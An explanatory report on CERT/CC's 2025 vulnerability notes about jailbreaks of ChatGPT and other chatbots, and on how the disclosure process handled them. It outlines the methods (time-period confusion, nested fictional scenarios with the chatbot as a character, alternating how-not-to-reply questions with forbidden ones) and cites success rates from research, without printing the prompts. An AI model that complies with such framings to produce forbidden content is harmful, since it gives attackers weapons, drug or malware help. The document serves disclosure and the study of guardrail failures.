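# CERT/CC's 2025 vulnerability notes on jailbreaks that worked across many AI chatbots

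## What is CERT/CC, and how does it handle a flaw that many companies share?

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that passes reports of software flaws from the people who find them to the companies that can fix them. In 2025 it did the same for jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead an AI chatbot to produce content it should refuse to produce. A January note covered one jailbreak of OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published by CERT/CC on 25 April as VU#667211, describes two jailbreaks that, by CERT/CC's account, worked on up to eight services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC had developed its procedure for ordinary software, and that procedure explains some of the notes' odd features, such as the label "Unknown" beside the names of well-known companies.

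CERT/CC was created in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. DARPA, the US military's research agency, directed its creation. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of flaws ever since, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It is part of the university's Software Engineering Institute, which the U.S. Department of Defense sponsors and describes as a nonprofit, public–private partnership that does research for the government. The Department of Homeland Security funds the disclosure work, according to a notice on CERT/CC's documentation site, which adds that the views there should not be taken as official government positions (CERT/CC, 2025). The vulnerability notes are marked "Sponsored by CISA", referring to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which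 is part of Homeland Security.

CERT/CC receives federal money but is not a regulator. Its procedures include no fines or orders, and its deadline sets only when CERT/CC will publish, not when a company must have a fix ready. CERT/CC says in *For Vendors*, its advice page for companies, that its goal is "not to override vendor policy" but to keep disclosure transparent. Legal duties come from elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), a federal directive requires US civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar obligation on suppliers operating in the European Union. Under CERT/CC's own procedure, a company that ignores it faces a public note recording that the company did not respond.

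### The course of an ordinary case

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC uses "vendor" to mean any company whose product may have the flaw. A finder dealing with one responsive vendor doesn't need a third party, and CERT/CC usually recommends that finders try the vendor first. CERT/CC says it considers stepping in when a vendor has been silent for about two weeks, the two sides need a mediator, the finder wants to stay anonymous, or the flaw affects several vendors and one person would struggle to deal with them all.

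CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) describes a typical shared flaw. Apple's file system can treat two spellings, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same file name, but various archive and packaging tools compared names byte by byte and treated them as different files. An attacker could use the second spelling to get past a tool's checks and overwrite a protected file. The vendors had made the same mistake in separate code, so each had to fix its own, and several issued patches.

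According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a case of this kind begins when the finder submits a web form and gets a tracking number. The report is then marked "Pending", and the coordinators may ask the finder questions during that time. A first response typically takes 24 to 48 hours, and the decision whether to accept the case may take longer. CERT/CC commonly declines reports that lack strong evidence, have a low severity score, or come from people who want only an identifier or only publicity. Software with few users tends to score low. CERT/CC also declines some good reports because it has limited time and staff. It described the April jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but accepted them, presumably because they worked across so many services.

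CERT/CC must then find someone at each company who will read the report. Since 2020 it has used VINCE for this, an online platform where finders, vendors and coordinators share a case. VINCE accounts belong to individuals, who join a group for their company, and CERT/CC uses a two-person validation for people it does not already know. If a company has no group, CERT/CC looks for a security contact another way, and it acknowledges that reasonable efforts sometimes fail. CISA has also been hard to reach. In May 2026, CISA learned from a journalist that some of its cloud keys were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security, the researcher who found them had sent nine emails without getting an answer.

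When CERT/CC adds a vendor to a case, the vendor gets an email and can join a discussion with the coordinators, the other vendors and usually the finder. Any of them can also write to the coordinators privately. CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the flaw is real (and if not, why not), whether a recent or upcoming release already addresses it, when a fix might otherwise be available, and what further information the vendor needs. The vendor then picks a status for each flaw in the case and may add a statement. By default, only the coordinators see these answers before publication, but a vendor can choose to share its own with the other vendors.

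CERT/CC typically circulates a draft for comment one to two weeks before publication. If a vendor has not replied, CERT/CC tries to warn any "downstream" companies that build the vendor's product into their own, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway. The public advisory is called a vulnerability note, and it often appears alongside separate advisories from the vendors or the finder. CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its own site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

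On 17 September 2026 CISA opened VINCE-NT, a successor to VINCE that it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reports that CISA plans to transfer active cases over the following weeks and leave inactive ones on the old system. On VINCE-NT a vendor is called a "supplier" and a finder is called a "reporter". CERT/CC handled the 2025 jailbreak cases on the original VINCE, which used the older terms.

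### The 45 days

By default, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the initial report, whether or not any vendor has a patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list in October of that year, and the wording has barely changed. CERT/CC reasons that 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one would not help. It considers waiting indefinitely no better, because finders who see nothing happen often feel that they must go public to force the vendor to act.

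CERT/CC will probably publish sooner than usual if it has evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, or if the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when a fix requires changing an established standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate the date, and CERT/CC may decide not to publish at all.

CERT/CC is inconsistent about when the 45-day period starts. In its policy, the period starts with the initial report, but in its instructions to finders and vendors, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor. With one vendor the difference should be small, since CERT/CC undertakes to forward reports as soon as is practical. With many vendors it can be large, because CERT/CC may reach some of them weeks after others, as it did in the April case, and still publish for all of them on the same day. The last vendors to hear then have much less than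 45 days to respond. CISA's own disclosure programme uses the later starting point. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after the first contact attempt if a vendor is unresponsive or will not agree to a reasonable timetable.

### Statuses, identifiers and scores

CERT/CC has given every vendor in a vulnerability note one of three statuses since April 2010, according to its *Field Descriptions*. The default is "Unknown." CERT/CC marks a vendor "Affected" when it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge or the vendor's acknowledgement. It marks a vendor "Not Affected" largely on the vendor's word, unless it has strong evidence to the contrary.

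CERT/CC lists a vendor that never replies as Unknown, unless it has strong evidence of its own that the vendor's product is vulnerable. It also uses this label when it has received an answer but not yet processed it, or when it never found anyone to contact. Its current advice suggests that vendors choose Unknown while they are still investigating, or when their internal policy defines the terms differently. Readers can learn little from the label alone, but the vendor's entry also gives the date of notification and any statement the vendor made. These details help distinguish a company that CERT/CC never reached from one that it reached but that made no public reply.

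CERT/CC asks vendors to list a product as "Affected" even if they have already fixed the flaw or decided not to fix it, because customers may still be running the old version. "Not Affected" is for products that never had the flaw. CERT/CC considers that status very difficult to justify if the vendor is recommending any action in response to a report.

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own identifier, according to Nextgov's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025). Many vendors assign identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC assigns them when no vendor can or will. The April note lists no CVE identifier for either jailbreak.

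The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 10 June 2026* (2026), a Singapore government digest, "low" scores end at 3.9 and "critical" scores begin at 9.0. CERT/CC stopped including CVSS scores in its notes in May 2020, but its guidance to people who find vulnerabilities still describes a version of CVSS as a tool for sorting incoming reports.

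CSAF, the Common Security Advisory Framework, is a standard machine-readable format for security advisories. CISA and four allied agencies recommended it to software suppliers in July 2026. CERT/CC also published the April note in CSAF, but CERT/CC supports only two statuses in that format, "known affected" and "known not affected", neither of which fits a vendor marked Unknown. The April file's product list includes only DeepSeek, the one vendor with any other status. A security team whose software checked that list for OpenAI or Google would find no entry.

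### Why a jailbreak fits the procedure badly

A guardrail is any measure, in an AI model or around it, meant to stop a chatbot from producing forbidden content. For example, the provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public) may train the model to refuse certain requests and may add a separate filter that checks its replies. A jailbreak uses what the user types to get past these measures.

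People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and CERT/CC used the second term for one of the April jailbreaks in the CSAF file. In the more serious form of prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a chatbot that reads the text while doing a task for its user follows them as if the user had given them. The user is the victim, and may lose private data or find that the chatbot has acted against their wishes. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden content, and any harm falls on other people later, when the user acts on it. Prompt injection of this kind resembles a conventional security flaw because an outsider gains access to something that belongs to somebody else. A jailbreak on its own need not expose any data or damage any system, so CVSS, which measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems,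 has little to measure. A vendor can therefore dispute in good faith that a jailbreak is a vulnerability at all.

Even when a vendor accepts the label, the procedure fits chatbots poorly. CERT/CC describes coordination as an effort to produce a patch, which users then install, but a hosted model runs on the provider's own machines. The provider can change the model, its instructions or its filters for everybody at once, often without a version number that an outsider could cite. Nobody is left running the old version, but the advisory loses its most useful line, which names the vulnerable versions and the first safe one. The April CSAF file lists "DeepSeek Products" with no version. Chatbots are not the whole reason for that gap, since CERT/CC's files generally identify vendors and not specific products, but DeepSeek could not easily have supplied a version either.

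Evidence is also harder to agree on. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so a chatbot may refuse an input on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. A finder can report that a jailbreak works while a vendor that tries it five times, perhaps after an unannounced change to the model, reports that it doesn't, and both can be honest. A success rate over many attempts on a stated date would be the natural way to settle the disagreement, but CERT/CC's statuses have no place to record one.

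Fixes for jailbreaks are also usually incomplete. After a provider trains its model against one jailbreak or blocks its wording with a filter, a paraphrase of the same idea may still work. By contrast, a programmer who corrects the file-name comparison in an archive tool removes the error and can test that it is gone. The "Affected" status never changes, so it remains accurate after a jailbreak repair, but customers cannot tell from it whether the jailbreak still works.

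## How did a ChatGPT jailbreak come to CERT/CC in the first place?

CERT/CC had already faced some of these difficulties in its January 2025 case, a ChatGPT jailbreak called "Time Bandit". David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found the jailbreak in November 2024. He first tried to report it elsewhere but had trouble getting anyone to take the report. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, referred him to CERT/CC after OpenAI did not respond to the site, and described the case in *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* (2025). CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its vulnerability note, VU#733789, on 30 January 2025.

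### What Kuszmar found

According to EM360Tech, Kuszmar found the jailbreak while doing interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its output. He attributed it to "temporal confusion", meaning that ChatGPT lost track of whether it was in the past, the present or the future. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* also attributes it to the limited ability of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to tell what period it was in, and to its ability to combine a historical setting with knowledge of modern technology.

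A language model has no clock. It estimates the date from its training text and from what the provider or user tells it, so it isn't surprising that a user could mislead it. It is less clear why this also got past the guardrails. Perhaps the historical setting made a forbidden request resemble a history question, which ChatGPT would normally answer. If so, a model that knew the exact date might have had the same weakness. CERT/CC could establish through testing that the jailbreak worked, but not why. It adopted a version of Kuszmar's explanation ("time line confusion") and added a second term, "procedural ambiguity", which it did not define.

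CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) treats the jailbreak as two vulnerabilities, because a user could create the confusion either in ordinary conversation or through ChatGPT's web search feature. The conversational version worked without an account, while the search version required the user to log in. This difference matters to a provider, which can suspend an account or review its history but can do much less about an anonymous visitor. CERT/CC numbered the two versions separately within the case, but neither has a CVE identifier.

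### Looking for someone to tell

Most of what is known about Kuszmar's first attempts to report the jailbreak comes from his interview with BleepingComputer. By his account, he could not reach anyone at OpenAI. He was referred to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay people who report flaws within a stated scope) for OpenAI and others, but he declined to file a report there. He also tried CISA and the FBI, and neither helped him.

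Other outlets repeated this account with more confidence than the evidence allows. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI and various US authorities did not listen to Kuszmar. EM360Tech also describes him trying to contact OpenAI and officials. Both relied on BleepingComputer's reporting, so they do not corroborate it. His account is plausible, and the distress he described to BleepingComputer at getting no adequate response suggests that he took the matter seriously. But it cannot show how the recipients handled his messages. An agency may have read a clear report and ignored it, or nobody reading its general inbox may have recognised his message as a vulnerability report, which would be a different failure.

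By Kuszmar's account, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd and he chose not to file there. If that is right, his choice caused some of the delay, along with the difficulty of reaching OpenAI. A Bugcrowd report might not have worked either, because OpenAI's reporting rules determined whether a jailbreak could count as a bug at all.

BleepingComputer's failure to get an answer from OpenAI is better evidence because the site was reporting its own experience. But a company's press office may ignore a journalist's inquiry even if its security team handles vulnerability reports promptly. Still, neither Kuszmar nor the news site, which has long covered security, found anyone at OpenAI who would discuss the jailbreak with them.

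BleepingComputer then directed Kuszmar to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, and Kuszmar says he had already contacted CISA. If so, the agency could have referred him to VINCE itself.

Kuszmar's case suited CERT/CC fairly well. He said OpenAI had not responded, and an unresponsive vendor is one of CERT/CC's usual reasons for stepping in. The report concerned a single company, so CERT/CC did not yet have to deal with a flaw shared across the industry. CERT/CC has not explained why it accepted the case. It could easily have declined, because the flaw had no CVE identifier or version number for a fix, and it did not let an attacker into anyone's system.

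### Six weeks with OpenAI

CERT/CC notified OpenAI in mid-December and published at the end of January, exactly 45 days later. That is CERT/CC's default period before disclosure, and it evidently counted from the notice to OpenAI rather than from Kuszmar's report, unless both came on the same day. OpenAI therefore had the full period, although it included Christmas and New Year.

Kuszmar found the jailbreak in November, so between 16 and 45 days passed before CERT/CC notified OpenAI. At the upper end, reaching the company took as long as the 45 days CERT/CC then gave it to respond.

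CERT/CC tested the jailbreak itself and got it to work. ChatGPT deleted the tester's prompt and displayed a message that the prompt violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row. CERT/CC also found that success depended partly on the historical period chosen.

The most informative result in the note is that ChatGPT answered a prompt even though the service deleted it. Some part of the service had evidently recognised the request as forbidden. A likely explanation is that a separate filter removed the user's text from view while the model, which already had the text, went on writing its reply. CERT/CC does not say whether this was the cause. If it was, OpenAI could train the model to resist the historical framing and also block the model's reply whenever the filter flagged a prompt.

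The result also doesn't fit well with CERT/CC's description of the jailbreak. CERT/CC says that if a user strays from the chosen historical period, the prompt is detected and removed, which suggests that removal means the attempt failed. In the tests, the attempt succeeded even though ChatGPT removed the prompt.

CERT/CC doesn't give dates or a success rate for its tests, or say whether it tried again after OpenAI made changes. The deletions could have come from a filter OpenAI had used all along or been an early part of its response to the report, and a reader would need to know which to judge the repair.

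CERT/CC was less restrained about the possible consequences. It warned that a motivated attacker could use the jailbreak on a large scale to produce phishing emails and malware, and to get instructions for making weapons or drugs. It added that a legitimate service such as ChatGPT could act as a proxy that hides malicious activity, presumably because traffic to a popular chatbot attracts less suspicion than traffic to a criminal site. CERT/CC cited no case of anyone using Time Bandit in these ways, and it did not assess whether ChatGPT's answers were correct or would have helped someone who could already use a search engine. Its tests support the narrower claim that ChatGPT answered requests its guardrails should have blocked.

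### "Mitigated" and "Unknown"

In the note's "Solution" section, CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and writes that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability. Taken literally, this contradicts the vendor information further down, where CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" for both versions of the jailbreak and says it has not received a statement from the vendor.

The most likely reason is that CERT/CC was recording two kinds of communication. The vendor entry displays what a vendor submits through VINCE, but spokespeople usually work for a press office and send their comments by email, so OpenAI could have given CERT/CC a comment without anyone filling in the VINCE form. Timing may also have played a part. CERT/CC first released the note at 14:43 UTC on 30 January and last updated it, to revision 4, at 20:32 that day. The spokesperson's comment could have arrived between those times,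 after CERT/CC had prepared the vendor entry, though the published history does not show what changed.

Neither possibility explains the status. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak several times and called it a vulnerability in the note's title. Under CERT/CC's own rules, "Affected" seems to have been the right label, whether or not OpenAI had replied or fixed the problem. CERT/CC may have left the default in place by mistake, or it may have preferred to let OpenAI decide whether a jailbreak counted as a vulnerability in its product.

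CERT/CC says that OpenAI mitigated Time Bandit, but the OpenAI spokesperson's comment does not confirm this. The spokesperson thanks the recipient for disclosing the findings and says that OpenAI does not want people to use its models for malicious purposes. The spokesperson adds that the company is "constantly working" to make the models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. The comment does not mention Time Bandit, describe a change, or give a date. CERT/CC may have relied on something OpenAI said in private or on further testing, but it does not give the basis for its claim or describe the mitigation.

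The note's "Solution" section describes a vendor that responded and acted, but the vendor entry looks the same as that of a company that ignored the whole process. A security team could draw opposite conclusions depending on which part it read. A team relying on software to read CERT/CC's advisories would learn even less, because CERT/CC left the product list empty in the machine-readable version.

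### Whether the jailbreak still worked

BleepingComputer reproduced the jailbreak and reported that it still worked despite OpenAI's efforts. Both this report and CERT/CC's note could be right if OpenAI's change blocked only some attempts. In security work, mitigating a flaw means making it harder to exploit or less harmful, so a mitigated flaw can still be exploitable. Readers who took "mitigated" to mean "fixed" would have been wrong, but the note didn't warn them.

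BleepingComputer also tried the jailbreak on Gemini, Google's chatbot, and had limited success. This informal test is weak evidence and doesn't show how often the jailbreak would have worked on Gemini, but it was an early sign that the weakness might not be limited to OpenAI. CERT/CC named only OpenAI in the January note, so Google has no entry there, not even one with the status "Unknown".

Kuszmar went on to report more jailbreaks. A contributor listing, Ghost's *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, credits him with discovering four: Time Bandit, 1899, Severance and "Inception", which is one of the two in CERT/CC's April note. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an essay dated 14 July 2026 in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) claims that his exploits worked on nearly all the major language models. This claim goes well beyond what CERT/CC tested in January,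 which was only ChatGPT.

The essay opens with Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, playing the video game Fortnite in the autumn of 2025. According to AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), which reproduces the opening, they chatted with the game's Darth Vader character until it told them how to count cards at blackjack and how to make napalm. Someone who finds a problem like this must first decide which company to tell, because the game's publisher may not have built the language model inside it. Besides better reporting, Kuszmar wants companies to deploy language models more slowly and be more open about them, and he wants large-scale research into their safety before society relies on them further.

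On 27 July 2026, about two weeks after the essay's date, CERT/CC re-released the machine-readable version of the Time Bandit note. The note's references now include the essay alongside BleepingComputer's article. CERT/CC kept the statement that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, and the product list was still empty.

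## What did the April 2025 note report?

The April note covers two jailbreaks. David Kuszmar, who had found Time Bandit, reported one, which he named "Inception". Jacob Liddle reported the other, which CERT/CC does not name. Christopher Cullen wrote the note, as he did the January one. CERT/CC published it on 25 April and last revised it on 29 April. The "GPT services" in its title are chatbots from any company, not only ChatGPT. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a general type of language model.

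### The two jailbreaks

In the Inception jailbreak, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then sets up a second scenario inside it. As the conversation continues within the inner scenario, the chatbot may produce content that its guardrails should block. In the machine-readable CSAF version of the note, CERT/CC adds that the user tells the chatbot to picture itself as a character in a "structured environment". The web page doesn't mention a character, and CERT/CC doesn't explain whether the jailbreak depends on the role-play, the nesting or both.

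In Liddle's jailbreak, the user asks the chatbot how it should not reply to a certain request. The user then asks it to respond normally, and moves back and forth between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. In the CSAF version, CERT/CC describes the request as coming from "another AI". This probably means that the user poses as one, though the awkward wording allows other readings. The opening question can be innocent, since somebody writing rules for a customer-service chatbot might ask for examples of replies to avoid.

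### The services on the two lists

CERT/CC lists eight services as affected by Inception: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok (which it attributes to "Twitter/X"), Meta AI and Mistral AI. The list for Liddle's jailbreak is the same except that it omits Meta AI.

Meta AI may have resisted Liddle's jailbreak, or nobody may have tried it there. An accidental omission is less likely. Both lists contain the same formatting error, which puts Copilot under Claude as if it were an Anthropic product, so Cullen probably copied the longer list and deliberately removed Meta AI.

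The larger difficulty is that CERT/CC lists only the chatbots on which the jailbreaks worked. Getting past the guardrails of all eight chatbots tried would be more striking than getting past eight out of twenty. But the eight include most of the best-known chatbots of the time, so the problem would matter even if the jailbreaks had failed on others.

The results for two of the eight services, ChatGPT and Copilot, are also not fully independent. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT is more likely than usual to work on Copilot. With Copilot counted under OpenAI, the note describes Inception as working on models from seven developers and Liddle's jailbreak on models from six.

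It isn't always clear what the finders tested, either. "DeepSeek" and "Mistral AI" are company names, and both companies, like Meta, had released models that anyone could download and run. A company's own chatbot may have filters that a downloaded copy lacks, and the company can fix its chatbot but not the copies. CERT/CC refers to "services" throughout, so the finders probably tested the companies' own chatbots.

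CERT/CC is inconsistent about DeepSeek. It lists DeepSeek among the services on which Inception works, but gives its status for the same jailbreak as "Not Affected" in the vendor entry. In a single entry of the CSAF version, CERT/CC gives DeepSeek as an example of a service that Inception can defeat and also records it as "known not affected". The description apparently comes from the report and the status from DeepSeek.

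### How similar was the wording?

The April case was unusual because CERT/CC claimed that the same jailbreaks worked almost everywhere with little change. CERT/CC makes this claim more strongly in the note's description, where the jailbreaks work with "the exact same syntax", than in the overview, where they work with "almost the exact same syntax".

"Syntax" is an odd word here because in programming it means the form a command must take, while a chatbot accepts ordinary language. CERT/CC probably means the wording of the prompts. It could also mean that the finders followed the same pattern in different words, which would be a weaker result.

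If the wording was identical, a person with no skill could copy a prompt from one chatbot to the next, and providers could at least warn one another about the specific text. If it was only almost identical, the significance of the result depends on what was changed. Replacing one chatbot's name with another's would hardly matter. But if a finder reworded the prompt after each refusal until the chatbot complied, the successes would be poor evidence of a shared weakness, because enough rewording could get past eight chatbots that each had a different one.

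Both jailbreaks also take several messages, so "exact same" is hard to accept for a whole conversation. The user's later messages may have to fit the chatbot's replies, which differ between chatbots. Perhaps the finders used the same opening everywhere and adapted the rest, which would explain the "almost". The more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

CERT/CC concludes from the similar wording that many popular AI systems have a "systemic weakness". If accurate, the results show that the weakness was widespread, but not that the chatbots all failed for the same reason, which "systemic" can also suggest.

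### Low severity, higher risk

CERT/CC calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but says their systemic nature raises the risk of an attack. The two statements are compatible because severity concerns the harm a flaw allows, while risk also depends on how likely people are to exploit it.

"Low" is a verbal judgement, and CERT/CC published no score to support it. The note's data record has fields for how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, what access they would need and whether anyone had already exploited it, but CERT/CC left them all empty. These fields are probably left over from older scoring methods, so CERT/CC may have left them blank out of general practice more than any doubt about this case.

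A jailbreak is arguably more dangerous if it works on many chatbots. When one provider blocks it, users can move to another chatbot, so it stays useful until every provider has blocked it. People also have more reason to share a prompt that works on whichever chatbot the recipient uses.

On the other hand, someone who wants a phishing email needs only one chatbot that will write it. If ChatGPT already does, seven more add little. A jailbreak's ability to work on many chatbots therefore matters mainly because it prolongs access, and it matters less if other jailbreaks are easy to find. CERT/CC doesn't discuss how many other jailbreaks were available in April 2025. Its claim of heightened risk is reasonable, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the risk rose.

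The consequences CERT/CC describes are not specific to the two jailbreaks either, and are nearly the same ones, from weapons instructions to malware, that it listed in January for Time Bandit. One sentence in the April note refers to an attacker exploiting "this jailbreak", in the singular, so Cullen may have adapted the earlier text. The warnings cover what any working jailbreak might make possible, and are not evidence that either finder obtained working malware or usable weapons instructions.

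### What CERT/CC left out

In January, CERT/CC had named the model and described its own tests of Time Bandit. The April note contains no comparable details for any of the eight services.

The missing model versions make the claims hard to check. A provider usually offers several models under one product name and replaces them every few months. CERT/CC began notifying vendors on 6 March, 50 days before it published the note, so at least some of the finders' results were probably more than seven weeks old by publication. A researcher who tried a similar jailbreak in May and was refused could not have known whether the provider had fixed the chatbot or the finder had used a different model.

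CERT/CC also gives no number of attempts and no success rate, so its lists do not distinguish a chatbot on which a jailbreak worked once from one on which it worked every time. A chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a finder who tries it twenty times on one chatbot has about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and could then truthfully report that it "works" there. A low rate would not make the jailbreak harmless, because an attacker can easily try again. But a provider needs the rate to judge whether a repair has helped, and a customer needs it to compare one chatbot with another.

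CERT/CC also does not assess the chatbots' answers. An answer on an illicit topic could be anything from encyclopedia-level background to instructions someone could follow. Fictional framing makes this harder to judge, because a chatbot playing a role may write something that sounds expert but is wrong.

The only public details of the evidence come from DeepSeek's reply, which CERT/CC reproduces. In it, DeepSeek discusses an example containing supposed "internal parameters" and a "system prompt", the standing instructions that a provider gives its chatbot. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. At least one example therefore seems to have included a chatbot apparently revealing its own settings, which CERT/CC does not mention in its description of the jailbreaks.

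DeepSeek had an interest in playing down the report, and outsiders cannot check its conclusion, but language models do invent such details. In any jailbreak of this kind, the fictional role may lead a chatbot to say its restrictions are off, which doesn't prove that they are unless it then produces forbidden content. DeepSeek did accept that the example was a jailbreak, which gives the finders some support, since the company had little reason to agree with them.

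It is also unclear who tested the jailbreaks. CERT/CC writes that they work on the listed services but, unlike in January, does not say that it tried them itself. It may have tried them without saying so, or it may have relied on transcripts from Kuszmar and Liddle. If so, it must have found the transcripts fairly convincing, since it commonly declines reports that lack strong evidence. The "Unknown" status beside most of the companies does not show whether CERT/CC ran its own tests, because it gave OpenAI the same status in January after reproducing Time Bandit. It is not known whether each finder tested his own jailbreak on every listed service or whether somebody else extended the tests.

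Later coverage did not fill these gaps. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported the next week that various AI services "have been found vulnerable". Its account of the jailbreaks closely follows CERT/CC's, so it does not independently confirm the results.

In the "Solution" section, CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors have provided statements and changed their services "to prevent the jailbreak". It doesn't identify the vendors, describe the changes, or specify which of the two jailbreaks it means. The note contains only one vendor statement, from DeepSeek, which promises to keep improving its protections but reports no particular change. Other companies may have told CERT/CC more in private, but a customer can't tell from the published note whether a given chatbot is now safer.

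CERT/CC had a good reason to withhold the prompts, because anyone could have pasted them into a chatbot that was still vulnerable. But including the date of each test, the model used and the number of attempts would have helped providers and researchers without making either jailbreak easier to carry out.

### What the finders have published

CERT/CC's descriptions are the main public account of Liddle's jailbreak. The only outside reference in the note's data record is Kuszmar's personal website, and CERT/CC doesn't link to anything by Liddle. It also doesn't say how he discovered the jailbreak or whether he knew of Kuszmar's work.

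Kuszmar (2025) describes his discoveries in more general terms in *Exploiting Emergent Property-Based Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, the abstract of a talk he gave on 17 August 2025 at the hacker conference HOPE. He attributes such flaws to "emergent" behaviour, which arises from a complex system without anyone having designed it. He argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's "limited perception of reality" and so cause one failure to lead to others.

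This fits his own two jailbreaks well enough. Time Bandit confused ChatGPT about the date, and Inception places the chatbot inside a fiction within a fiction. It fits Liddle's jailbreak less well, because asking how not to reply doesn't require a false setting, unless posing as "another AI" counts as one. If Liddle's jailbreak worked for some other reason, the April note describes two separate widespread weaknesses.

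Kuszmar also claims that the resulting failures go "far beyond traditional filter bypasses". DeepSeek had called the example it received a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC's "low severity" assessment is closer to DeepSeek's view. Kuszmar's case would be stronger if he showed that the failures persist after a provider retrains the model, or that they cause harm other than forbidden text. He promises real examples in the abstract but gives no test results there.

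He describes this class of flaws as unpatched, four months after CERT/CC wrote that vendors had changed their services. Both statements could be true, since a provider might have blocked the reported version of Inception without blocking related jailbreaks.

The April note is the closest thing to published support for Kuszmar's claim, in his IEEE Spectrum essay, that his exploits worked on nearly all the major models. But its list of eight services covers only Inception, while the essay's claim covers several exploits. Even for Inception, the note may not be independent support, because the list probably came from Kuszmar unless CERT/CC ran its own tests.

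## Why can the same prompt work on models from different companies?

CERT/CC conflates three claims when it infers a "systemic weakness" from the similar wording of the April jailbreaks. The first is that a technique, such as setting one fiction inside another, works on many chatbots, even if the user has to word it differently for each one. The second is that the same prompt works on many chatbots word for word. The third is that the chatbots all fail for the same underlying reason. CERT/CC reports the first and probably the second, and infers the third from them.

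The wording alone can't establish that cause. Since 2023, researchers have studied why jailbreaks carry over between companies' models, and some of their results support CERT/CC's conclusion better than its own note does.

### The 2023 explanations

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways this can go wrong. The first is "competing objectives", where the training to be helpful conflicts with the training to refuse, and a jailbreak sets up a request so that the model helps instead of refusing. The second is "mismatched generalization", where refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so the model may follow an unusual request that it would have refused in plain form. Both problems could arise at any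 company that trains its models this way.

Inception fits the idea of competing objectives well, since people expect a chatbot to write fiction when they ask for it. A story within a story may also be rarer in refusal training than a direct request, in which case both explanations would apply. CERT/CC doesn't offer its own explanation.

Wei and his co-authors tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. To test the idea of competing objectives, they reversed or neutralised the part of a jailbreak that was supposed to create the conflict. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent for one jailbreak and from 25 per cent to zero for another. This is decent evidence, but the researchers could not examine how either company had trained its models and called their confirmation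 indirect.

Wei and colleagues' results also show that a prompt that works on one model can fail on another, even when other techniques work on both. A popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-4 for 75 per cent of the requests and on Claude v1.3 for none. On a further 317 requests, the figures were 86 per cent and zero. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude so heavily against harmful role play that it refused even a harmless request presented as role play. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, though their results show one that succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. The training did not protect Claude from other methods. The strongest combination of techniques worked on 94 per cent of the original requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model.

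If CERT/CC is right about the "exact same syntax", then, Inception was more portable than the popular role-play prompts of two years earlier.

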